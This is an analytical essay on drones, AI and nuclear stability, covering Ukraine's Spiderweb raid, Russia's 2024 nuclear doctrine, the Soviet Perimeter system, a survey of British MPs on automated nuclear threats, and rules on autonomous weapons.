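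Russia had been using these bombers to launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Small drones gave Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, a way to attack the bombers at bases it had few other means of reaching.

### How Moscow responded

President Putin told President Trump on 4 June that he would "have to respond", according to Axios' *Putin tells Trump he'll hit Ukraine back for surprise drone attack* (2025). The following night Russia launched a large drone and missile attack on Kyiv and other parts of Ukraine, which CNN's Christian Edwards described as its initial retaliation. American officials warned that a larger and more varied attack would follow, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider’s Web yet to come* (2025). It is hard to tell how much of the bombing was retaliation, because Russia had launched 472 drones at Ukraine, then a record,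 the night before the raid.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons, and in the days after the raid CSIS found no public sign that it had changed its nuclear posture. Russia has done plenty of nuclear signalling since, including an exercise in May 2026 and a bomber patrol near NATO territory the following month. Schneider (2026), in *Russia’s May 2026 Nuclear Exercise*, interprets both as attempts to intimidate the West while the war was going badly, not as a delayed response to the raid.

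One explanation for the restraint is that the bombers had in practice become conventional weapons. Starchak (2025) argues in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that Russia made them legitimate targets by using them in Syria and Ukraine, and that its nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States, not at a local conventional war.

CSIS puts more weight on whose weapons Ukraine used. Moscow reacted mildly when Ukraine destroyed bombers with its own drones in 2023. But after Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia in November 2024, Moscow attacked Ukraine with the Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads. This may be why American involvement came up when Putin and Trump spoke. A Kremlin aide said Trump told Putin that Washington had not known of the raid beforehand, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump warns Putin will seek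 revenge for Ukrainian drone strikes* (2025).

In May 2024, a year before the bomber raid, Ukraine struck radars that Russia uses to detect nuclear missile launches, and a Russian deputy foreign minister warned of an "asymmetrical" response. Losing those radars could take minutes of warning from a government that may rely on launch on warning, whereas losing a bomber removes one means of retaliation.

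### What the 2024 doctrine says about drones

In November 2024, about six months before the raid, Putin approved new conditions for using nuclear weapons. The official English text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Four of its provisions could apply to an attack like Spiderweb.

| Provision | How the raid compares |
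|---|---|
| Russia may use nuclear weapons against conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory | The loss of about a dozen aircraft fell far short of this |
| It may use them if an enemy attacks critical facilities "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces" | CSIS thinks the raid met this condition, but Starchak thinks the losses did little to Russia's readiness to retaliate |
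| It may use them on reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in a massive attack and crossed its border | The drones took off inside Russia, after agents had smuggled them in |
| It treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state took part or gave support | Russian officials accused the West of involvement, and American and British officials denied knowing of the plan |

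Russia does not have to act when a condition is met, because the text leaves the decision to the president. The text also does not define "massive" or "critical", and it lists uncertainty about when Russia would use nuclear weapons as a principle of deterrence.

The provision on mass launches is the closest thing in any published doctrine to the indirect route, because it lets Russia use nuclear weapons in response to drones that have not yet hit anything. The 2020 version covered only ballistic missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*. But the new wording predates the raid and lists drones with aircraft, cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons. It does not mention autonomy, and a fleet of piloted bombers would also meet the condition.

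Russia has also been more restrained in practice than the text of its nuclear doctrine suggests. In March 2025 it reported shooting down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night, and it did not treat them as grounds for a nuclear response. A propeller-driven drone flying at 150 km/h takes about three hours to cover the 450 km from the Ukrainian border to Moscow, so a mass launch of such drones gives leaders much more time to respond than a ballistic missile does.

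Drones launched from a lorry parked beside an airfield give almost no warning. A drone that takes off 5 km from the runway and flies at 100 km/h arrives in three minutes, and a warning system built to detect missiles would not detect its launch. Launch on warning is therefore little use against a raid like Spiderweb. Guards, shelters and dispersal would help more, but Starchak explains that Russia had built no shelters for its bombers and had only four airfields suitable for basing them permanently. After earlier attacks on the Engels base, Russia moved some of them to Belaya and Olenya, where Ukraine's drones destroyed them.

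### Missiles that move

Parked bombers are the easiest part of a nuclear force to attack. Russia relies more on its missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues count 198 on mobile launchers. A rival would have to find these launchers and the missile submarines to take away Russia's ability to retaliate.

Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while algorithms combine data from drones, satellites and other sensors quickly enough to track each vehicle almost continuously. More accurate conventional weapons could then destroy the launchers without a nuclear strike. A government that feared this might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis.

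Horowitz's main reply is that an attacker who finds a launcher still has to destroy it. The attacker must send the location to a weapon, and the weapon must reach the launcher. A launcher that drives at 40 km/h during a missile's 30-minute flight can end up 20 km from where a drone saw it. The attacker also has to destroy every launcher at once while the defender uses decoys, jamming and camouflage.

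The same drones could leave Moscow fairly secure but terrify a government with a small arsenal, because destroying every launcher is much harder when there are many. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of Russia's 198 mobile missiles, and each attempt were independent, about ten would survive on average, with nearly 30 warheads between them. The chance of destroying all 198 would be about 1 in 26,000. Even with a 99 per cent chance against each missile, it would be only 14 per cent. Against a state with ten launchers, a 95 per cent chance against each would give the attacker a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all.

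Autonomous weapons could remove much of the delay that Horowitz's reply depends on. An armed drone already circling above a launcher doesn't have to transmit the launcher's position or wait for a missile. But it would have to survive for hours over hostile territory, and an attacker would need one near every launcher. Smuggling drones in by lorry avoids the flight across the border, but attacking 198 launchers spread over a country the size of Russia would take far more than five lorries.

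The launchers are also much easier to find when not moving. In peacetime most of them stay in garrisons at known locations, and submarines spend long periods in port. Starchak thinks docked submarines and missile systems could be the next targets of a raid like Spiderweb. A 1.6 kg charge that can wreck a bomber would do much less damage to a submarine's hull, so an attacker would need bigger drones. Horowitz's reply about moving targets assumes that a crisis has already given the defender a reason to disperse its forces, and he acknowledges that an attack without warning would be different.

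At a 2017 RAND workshop that Geist and Lohn describe, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find and target a rival's launchers. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the defender could always fool the software with misleading data. Both the software and the means of deceiving it have improved greatly since then.

### Submarines and the size of the sea

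Horowitz describes a similar danger at sea. A navy could place sensors in the narrow waters that submarines pass through, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use uncrewed craft to follow any submarine the sensors detect.

Small underwater craft have limited battery power and can carry only small sensors with short range. If each could detect a submarine within 5 km, about 18,000 would have to be deployed to cover the Barents Sea, where Russia's northern submarines operate. That assumes no overlap and no spares to replace craft that are recharging. Better software might improve detection, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that it would not solve the problem of communicating under water. A craft that found a submarine would have to tell others the submarine's location, keep following it, and guide a weapon to it, which can take hours or days.

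Detecting submarines in narrow waters would take fewer sensors. In their 2019 paper, however, Horowitz and colleagues argued that only British and Chinese missile submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach their main targets, and that China could use land-based missiles instead. A navy could also destroy the sensors or use decoys against them. Britain is more exposed than China because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

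Submarines may still become easier to track. Horowitz notes that the argument that they will stay hidden rests on assumptions about batteries, communications and algorithms, and that faster progress than experts expected would increase the danger. Governments also have to assess rivals' secret programmes, and may prefer to overestimate them.

### Confidence and risky automation

Horowitz proposes that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with automation, which offers speed and endurance but is somewhat less reliable. A government sure that its missiles will survive has little need for the speed and much to lose from an error, while one that expects to lose everything in the first hour may accept a higher risk of error to make sure it can retaliate.

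This would explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and why Horowitz expects North Korea or Pakistan to be more tempted to use it. It also implies, as Horowitz mentions in a note, that a state with more or better missiles may have less need for risky automation, which is awkward for arms control.

Russia fits this pattern less well. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, but it built the semi-automatic Perimeter system during the Cold War and is now developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Poseidon would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If Russia could not recall it, Russia and the United States might be trying to end a war while a nuclear strike was already on its way.

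Horowitz explains this by Russia's sense that its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, which leads it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. That may be right, but then the cause is doubt about Russia's conventional forces rather than about its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz also points to autocrats' distrust of their officers, the motive suggested earlier for China. That distrust would lead to much the same behaviour in Russia and North Korea.

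To test the proposition, researchers would need to measure a state's confidence in its forces independently of how much it automates. Otherwise they could explain any risky system by saying that its owner must have felt insecure. They could use the number of submarines at sea, the share of launchers outside their garrisons, and any internal documents that become public. The proposition would gain support if states automated warning or launch after losing confidence in their forces and reversed course after regaining it. It would lose support if a secure state automated its launch decisions, or if insecure states usually built more missiles and shelters while keeping people in charge.

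The United States, Britain, France and China have all said publicly that they will not let AI make key nuclear decisions. These promises are weak evidence of whether a state will let AI make such decisions, because states with arsenals of very different sizes have all made them and outsiders cannot check the software.

Spiderweb is a weak test of the proposition. Russia lost about 1 per cent of its strategic launchers, so Horowitz would expect little change in its nuclear posture, and none has become public. But a government that paid no attention to second-strike confidence might have reacted the same way. Russia's reaction would be much more informative if a rival followed one of its missile submarines for weeks and Moscow found out.

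## Automated nuclear retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and a 2026 survey of British politicians

A government that doubts its nuclear forces would survive a first strike may deliberately give up some of its choice over whether to retaliate. It can arrange for retaliation even if all its leaders are dead, or announce that a computer will launch and nobody can stop it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to do the first, and two American political scientists surveyed British politicians to test whether the second would work.

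### The minutes between launch and impact

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 10. Satellites can detect the flame of a missile's engines within a minute or two of launch, but a ground radar can't detect the warhead until it rises above the horizon. A warhead 1,000 km up comes into view when it is about 3,400 km away. If it covers 10,000 km in half an hour, it arrives about 10 minutes later.

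The time leaders have to decide depends heavily on what evidence they wait for. The table reuses the earlier example's invented figures of 2 minutes to detect an attack, 6 to verify it, 4 to pass on orders and 5 to launch.

| Leaders wait for | Time to decide, 30-minute flight | Time to decide, 10-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite data alone | 13 minutes | None |
| Radar confirmation, at minute 20 of the longer flight | 1 minute | None |
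| Nuclear explosions on their own territory | No deadline, if some missiles and someone able to order a launch survive | The same |

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the Soviet Union had no radars far outside its borders. Its satellites could confirm an attack but not give leaders more time. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet far east ran training data for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. The data showed a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

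Soviet planners avoided the deadline by preparing to retaliate after an attack. In peacetime their missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. If an alarm looked serious, the top leaders would confer and could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but launched nothing. They would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and could still choose not to retaliate. The planners expected heavy losses. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that the survivors could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

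Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missiles for more than 30 years, described a less patient approach in an interview recorded in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said that Moscow's basic plan was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders doubted that their missiles and communications would work after an attack. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, reply that pre-emption was never official doctrine, although it remained an option until Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

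### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Its computer reported a missile launch from the United States and then, according to Physics Today, four more. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and Petrov told headquarters that the alarm was false.

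Petrov had several other reasons for doubt. An American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and its operators knew it produced false alarms. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. A commission later found that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

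Podvig thinks the danger was smaller than in the popular story, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war by not passing on the warning. The National Security Archive describes Petrov's job as alerting his superiors for an immediate counter-strike, and quotes him as saying that "all I had to do was reach for the phone". But the alarm seems to have gone automatically through two higher command centres to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it. His report helped his superiors reach the right conclusion, though they would probably have reached it anyway. If they had believed the alarm, the most they would have done was send the preliminary command.

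Podvig's reconstruction relies on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents about Soviet accidents are public. If he is right, the decision to wait for explosions before retaliating did more to prevent a war than any one officer did. Petrov's report would have mattered far more to a government that had 13 minutes to decide and launched on satellite data alone.

Another Soviet malfunction shows more clearly how human judgement can help. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. Computers with the same instructions would all have carried it out.

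### How Perimeter worked

Waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating was risky because the first ones might kill everyone with the authority to respond. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was meant to solve this problem. The outline below combines Podvig's account with Blair's in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system.

1. Leaders who suspect an attack authorise a reserve command post to act under stated conditions.
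2. Sensors at the post check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The post checks its links to the leadership and the General Staff. If they still work, the decision stays with the leaders.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, the post sends a launch order.
5. Special rockets take off and broadcast the order as they fly over the missile fields, for about 30 minutes.
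6. The nuclear missiles launch, without any action by their local crews.

People had to authorise Perimeter, and machines carried out most of the steps after the launch order. Accounts conflict over who or what would send that order. Blair describes a small team that carried out mechanical procedures while the rest was "totally automated". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a transfer of authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, who could presumably still choose whether to launch.

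Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His director and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on the advice of a general, Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the military had stopped work on such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya report that several other interviewees said the automatic trigger did exist, for use only in a crisis.

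Podvig cites Soviet documents that may explain why memories differ. In the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a "threatening period", after telling the enemy. The idea did not win enough support, and the documents show that the system never operated in this mode. The documents are better evidence than recollections, but they do not show how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

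Blair's account rests partly on a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a rocket at a test site. In flight, that rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off towards Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the rockets could pass on an order, but it doesn't show whether a person or a sensor would have given the order in a war.

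A single accidental explosion could meet both of Perimeter's conditions. If one stray warhead hit Moscow, the sensors would register it and the links to the leadership would fail. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have treated a single detonation as an accident and held back. An officer in the bunker could also have wondered why no more warheads were arriving, but an automatic trigger would have launched every weapon it could.

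Perimeter could also give leaders more time. A leader who is confident that retaliation will follow anyway has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed alarm. The preliminary command also offered a step between doing nothing and starting a war. The United States pursued the same aim by delegating to people. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s some American commanders were authorized to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

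### Threatening by giving up control

Perimeter reassured Soviet leaders, but it could not deter an enemy who didn't know about it. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* satirizes the mistake of keeping such a system secret, with a Soviet doomsday machine that deters no one because Moscow has not yet announced it.

A state might make some otherwise unbelievable threats believable by announcing that a machine will carry them out. Suppose Russia invades a small NATO country and threatens to use nuclear weapons if the alliance intervenes. Carrying out the threat would invite nuclear retaliation, so NATO may expect Russia's president to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that giving a computer control of the launch removes that option, because the computer launches even when doing so is suicidal, unless someone has programmed it otherwise.

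Political scientists call this tying one's own hands, and usually explain it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve or crash. If both do this at the same moment, they crash. The same would happen if NATO's aircraft were already attacking when Russia switched on its machine.

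The threat can work even if the other side only half believes it. Let *q* be the chance, in NATO's estimation, that the machine is really switched on. Let *m* be the chance that the machine would launch if NATO intervened, and *h* the chance that a human leader would:

*perceived chance of a nuclear attack = q × m + (1 − q) × h*

Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 90 per cent and *h* is 5 per cent. NATO sees a 5 per cent risk if it is sure that no machine exists, and a 22 per cent risk if it thinks there is a one in five chance that the machine is on. A government could gain most of that increase by bluffing, without risking an accident.

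For the threat to work, backing down must also make the target safer, as Schelling's point about assurance implies. If the machine is prone to false alarms and stays on after NATO backs down, NATO has escaped only part of the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could make the target more willing to back down, but that is true only if the target expects the machine to be switched off afterwards.

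A mention of Perimeter in 2025 had little coercive effect, drawing a show of force instead of a concession. In a quarrel with President Trump on social media, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the system, also known as the Dead Hand. Trump answered on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions" (Axios, *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*, 2025). Three days later the Kremlin played down the move and urged restraint in nuclear rhetoric (Shelton, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, 2025). The episode was a poor test of the theory because Medvedev had set no clear condition and did not control the weapons.

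### The survey of British politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory in three surveys in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

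The researchers varied who would carry out the threat. In one version Putin keeps control, while in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on. Each member of the public read one version. Because only 117 members of Parliament took part, each of them read both, in random order.

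| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would launch if NATO intervened | 12.3 percentage points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change; about 39 per cent either way |
| Support for intervening | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
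| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change |

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, reports a change of over 13 points in the public's belief that Russia would launch, based on a sample of more than 1,000. The second survey was meant to be a harder test of the theory because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

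The nine-point drop is equivalent to about ten of the 117 MPs withdrawing their support for defending Estonia, which is puzzling because on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when the threat was automated, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a machine. Or they may have thought they would have a better excuse to give voters for backing down because the machine was unprecedented.

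The first explanation assumes that MPs dislike uncertainty about the risk as well as the risk itself. An MP who is confident that the risk is 39 per cent and one who thinks it could equally be 9 or 69 per cent face the same average risk, so the second would be readier to back down only if they disliked not knowing. The survey did not test either explanation. More information about the machine might restore support for intervening if uncertainty is the cause, but would do little if MPs mainly want an excuse.

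The effects are modest. In the first survey, 20 per cent of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed intervening, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others, but support was between 42 and 47 per cent in both groups. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), describes Britain as a harder test because it has its own nuclear weapons. According to the published version, the test is fair overall, partly because Russia's past threats and its record with Perimeter make the scenario more believable.

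The scenario also removed a real government's main obstacle, which is convincing an enemy that the machine is on. Respondents learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that no state is likely to show an enemy its source code, and that leaders are known to dislike giving up control. A claim might be more credible from an autocrat who distrusts his generals, or from a leader who is losing a war. If a leader were caught bluffing once, others would be less likely to believe the next claim.

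The survey's hypothetical Russian system was also much more dangerous than Perimeter because it would respond to conventional missiles and aircraft, whereas Perimeter required nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. In a war on Russia's border, the system's sensors would have to distinguish an attack in Estonia from nearby patrols and exercises, and misidentifying a single aircraft could start a nuclear war.

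### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own dead hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave so little time that an attack might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order retaliation. An enemy who knew that retaliation was automatic would have less to gain from such an attack.

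The proposal addresses a real gap, because American missile submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike but would have no orders to retaliate if nobody was left alive to give them. How much an automatic system would help depends on what triggers it. If it launches on warning, it can respond before the attack lands, but a false alarm like the one in 1983 could start a war. If it waits for explosions, a false alarm is less dangerous, but speed is no longer essential. Surviving commanders with delegated authority could then give the order instead, though one of them might launch without good reason.

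A permanently active system would also have to work without error for decades. If the chance of a false launch were one in 10,000 each day, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 31 per cent. Switching the system on for only 30 days of crisis would reduce this to 0.3 per cent, if false alarms were no more common in a crisis than at other times. But it would then offer no protection against a surprise attack, which its supporters worry about most.

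Hackers could make an automated retaliation system launch, perhaps to start a war between two of their enemies, or disable it just before an attack so that no retaliation followed. A government could cut the system off from outside networks, but the system would still need links to sensors and missiles, and an enemy could try to feed the sensors false data.

Pretending to have such a system would avoid these dangers, but the United States would find the bluff hard to sustain because Congress funds its weapons and officials talk to journalists. The bluff would also contradict what Washington told Beijing in 2024 about keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automated launch for NATO countries and recommend stronger second-strike forces instead. Their argument is the better one for the United States, because hardening its communications and adding command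 posts would close much of the same gap while leaving the launch decision to people.

### Software that gives leaders time to think

Automation can also help earlier in the process, by interpreting warning data for human decision-makers. Horowitz argues for using faster detection to give leaders more time, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. People under pressure tend to rely on intuition, so even a few extra minutes may improve a decision.

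The time software can save depends on which step is slow. Faster verification would help leaders who are willing to act on satellite data. A government that insists on radar confirmation would gain almost nothing, because radar cannot detect a warhead until it rises above the horizon. It could gain time by trusting the satellites alone, but would lose the independent check that radar provides. Schwartz and Horowitz add that faster processing is less valuable against a country with a small arsenal, whose few missiles would not produce much data.

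Better software could also reduce false alarms, but an alarm in quiet times would still probably be false. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days, an alarm is about 1,000 times as likely to be false as real. Even if software made false alarms 100 times rarer, an alarm would still be about ten times as likely to be false as real. In a crisis with a one in 100 chance of attack that day, however, an alarm from the original system would be about ten times as likely to be real as false. Petrov took such context into account when he judged a surprise attack unlikely, but a program with a fixed threshold would treat an alarm the same way in quiet times and in a crisis.

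Reliable warning systems can also be dangerous, because operators may trust them too much. Podvig thinks the poor record of Soviet warning systems helped prevent disaster, because operators were quick to suspect a fault. Horowitz similarly suggests that trusting good software slightly too little could guard against automation bias in missile warning. An officer whose system had given no false alarms for 20 years would have much less reason than Petrov to doubt the first one.

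## Rules meant to keep the choice with governments

Stanislav Petrov could question the alarm in 1983 because Soviet procedures gave a person the job of assessing it. Several governments have since adopted rules or made promises to keep people in such roles as weapons become more autonomous. Most of these rules aim to prevent malfunctions and unlawful attacks. A weapon can comply with them and still leave its government with too little time to decide or no mild response to choose.

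### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The United States has the most detailed public rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. A commander who decides on Monday what a drone may attack on Thursday might meet this standard. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't either, although NOTUS's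 *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who claimed that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop".

The directive defines unintended engagements more precisely, as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including more harm to civilians than the law and their orders allow. Designers must reduce the risk of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still letting the weapon do its job. The Patriot missile strike that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 fits this definition. The escort drone's action in Leys's patrol scenario probably doesn't, because its owners meant it to stop aircraft that endangered the fighter. The rule therefore helps prevent accidental escalation but does little to prevent inadvertent escalation.

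The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a period and an area that match its commanders' intentions, or else to stop or get further instructions from an operator. A submersible out of radio contact could not get instructions, so it would have to stop. But the directive sets no maximum period, so commanders could order the submersible to sink any Chinese navy ship until further notice. That order would match their intentions when they gave it, and the submersible could keep carrying it out after a ceasefire.

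The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. They check its testing, its legality, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. None of the listed checks covers how a rival might interpret the weapon's actions, and the directive does not mention escalation. It also leaves out several of the weapons most likely to matter in a crisis.

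| Weapon or use | Treatment | Relevance to a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapons | Outside the directive | Automated cyber exchanges could outpace any other kind of fighting |
| Mines | Outside the directive | They can stay active after a ceasefire, and newer ones such as Hammerhead choose their own targets |
| Supervised defence of ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks | No senior review | Phalanx and Patriot do this job, and may have only seconds to fire |
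| Supervised defence of uncrewed craft | No senior review | Two patrols of such craft could start shooting at each other |

The supervised defences must still meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgment. Cyber weapons and mines need not.

It can also be unclear whether a weapon needs the review. "Semi-autonomous" weapons are exempt, and they may attack a specific group of targets that a person has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones are then allowed to hunt for the tanks one by one, they do much of what an autonomous weapon does, but without having gone through the senior review.

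The deputy defence secretary can waive the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons in cases of "urgent military need", and commanders are most likely to ask for a waiver in a crisis. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has taken an active part in using armed drones. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Even strict limits on a weapon cannot reassure a rival that has no way to learn what they are.

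### A revision due in September 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to produce a new version of the directive by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one. Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the Pentagon applied that requirement strictly to weapons, it could not buy drones that fly without any radio link, like the ones Ukraine found at Zaporizhzhia.

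Some Democrats in Congress fear that the revision will weaken safeguards. Michael Horowitz, whose job at the Pentagon in 2022 included updating the directive, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could help by requiring human judgment by law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would make the directive's review a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need a way for people to intervene or end an attack, and would have to record how they chose their targets. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures and near misses.

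The bill addresses the power to recall weapons more directly than the directive does, and the records it requires would help investigators tell an accident from an attack. But operators cannot intervene through a jammed link, and a drone that blows itself up usually destroys its records. A built-in timer might count as a way to end an attack, if the Pentagon interpreted the law that way. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check all this, and the latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include safeguards in the final bill.

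### Promises about nuclear decisions

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites the agreement as evidence that even these rivals share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. If both governments keep the promise, neither will build a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself, and their leaders will still be able to choose not to retaliate.

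The two leaders' promise does not give a government more time to decide. A president who has 13 minutes to act on a computer's warning is still formally in control. The promise also does not cover conventional drones that could find mobile missile launchers, although fear of such drones might push a government towards launch on warning. The leaders did not define control or arrange any inspections.

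In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the United States went further and promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning systems, where automation bias is the main danger. The Biden administration repeated the commitment in guidance that accompanied its 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Trump's 2026 memorandum cancelled the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, and does not mention nuclear weapons.

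The Senate's draft bill would restore part of the commitment by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed to ban in a separate bill.

### A declaration without China or Russia

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. Governments that endorse it pledge to train people to guard against automation bias, to use methods that others can audit, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but the declaration is not legally binding. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz, but China and Russia have not. An early version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text of November 2023 left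 this out.

The declaration could help countries that fight side by side, since better training and testing might have prevented an American battery from shooting down a British Tornado jet. The declaration offers much less protection against a flash war, because the main rivals of the United States have made no commitments under it.

Even allies describe human control differently. The Cove, a website for professional education in the Australian Army, compares the American test with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Officers must decide what is appropriate under each standard, so two allies defending the same convoy could reach different answers.

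### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed binding rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

Governments ended their conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes a weaker mandate that asks countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also presents the result as modest.

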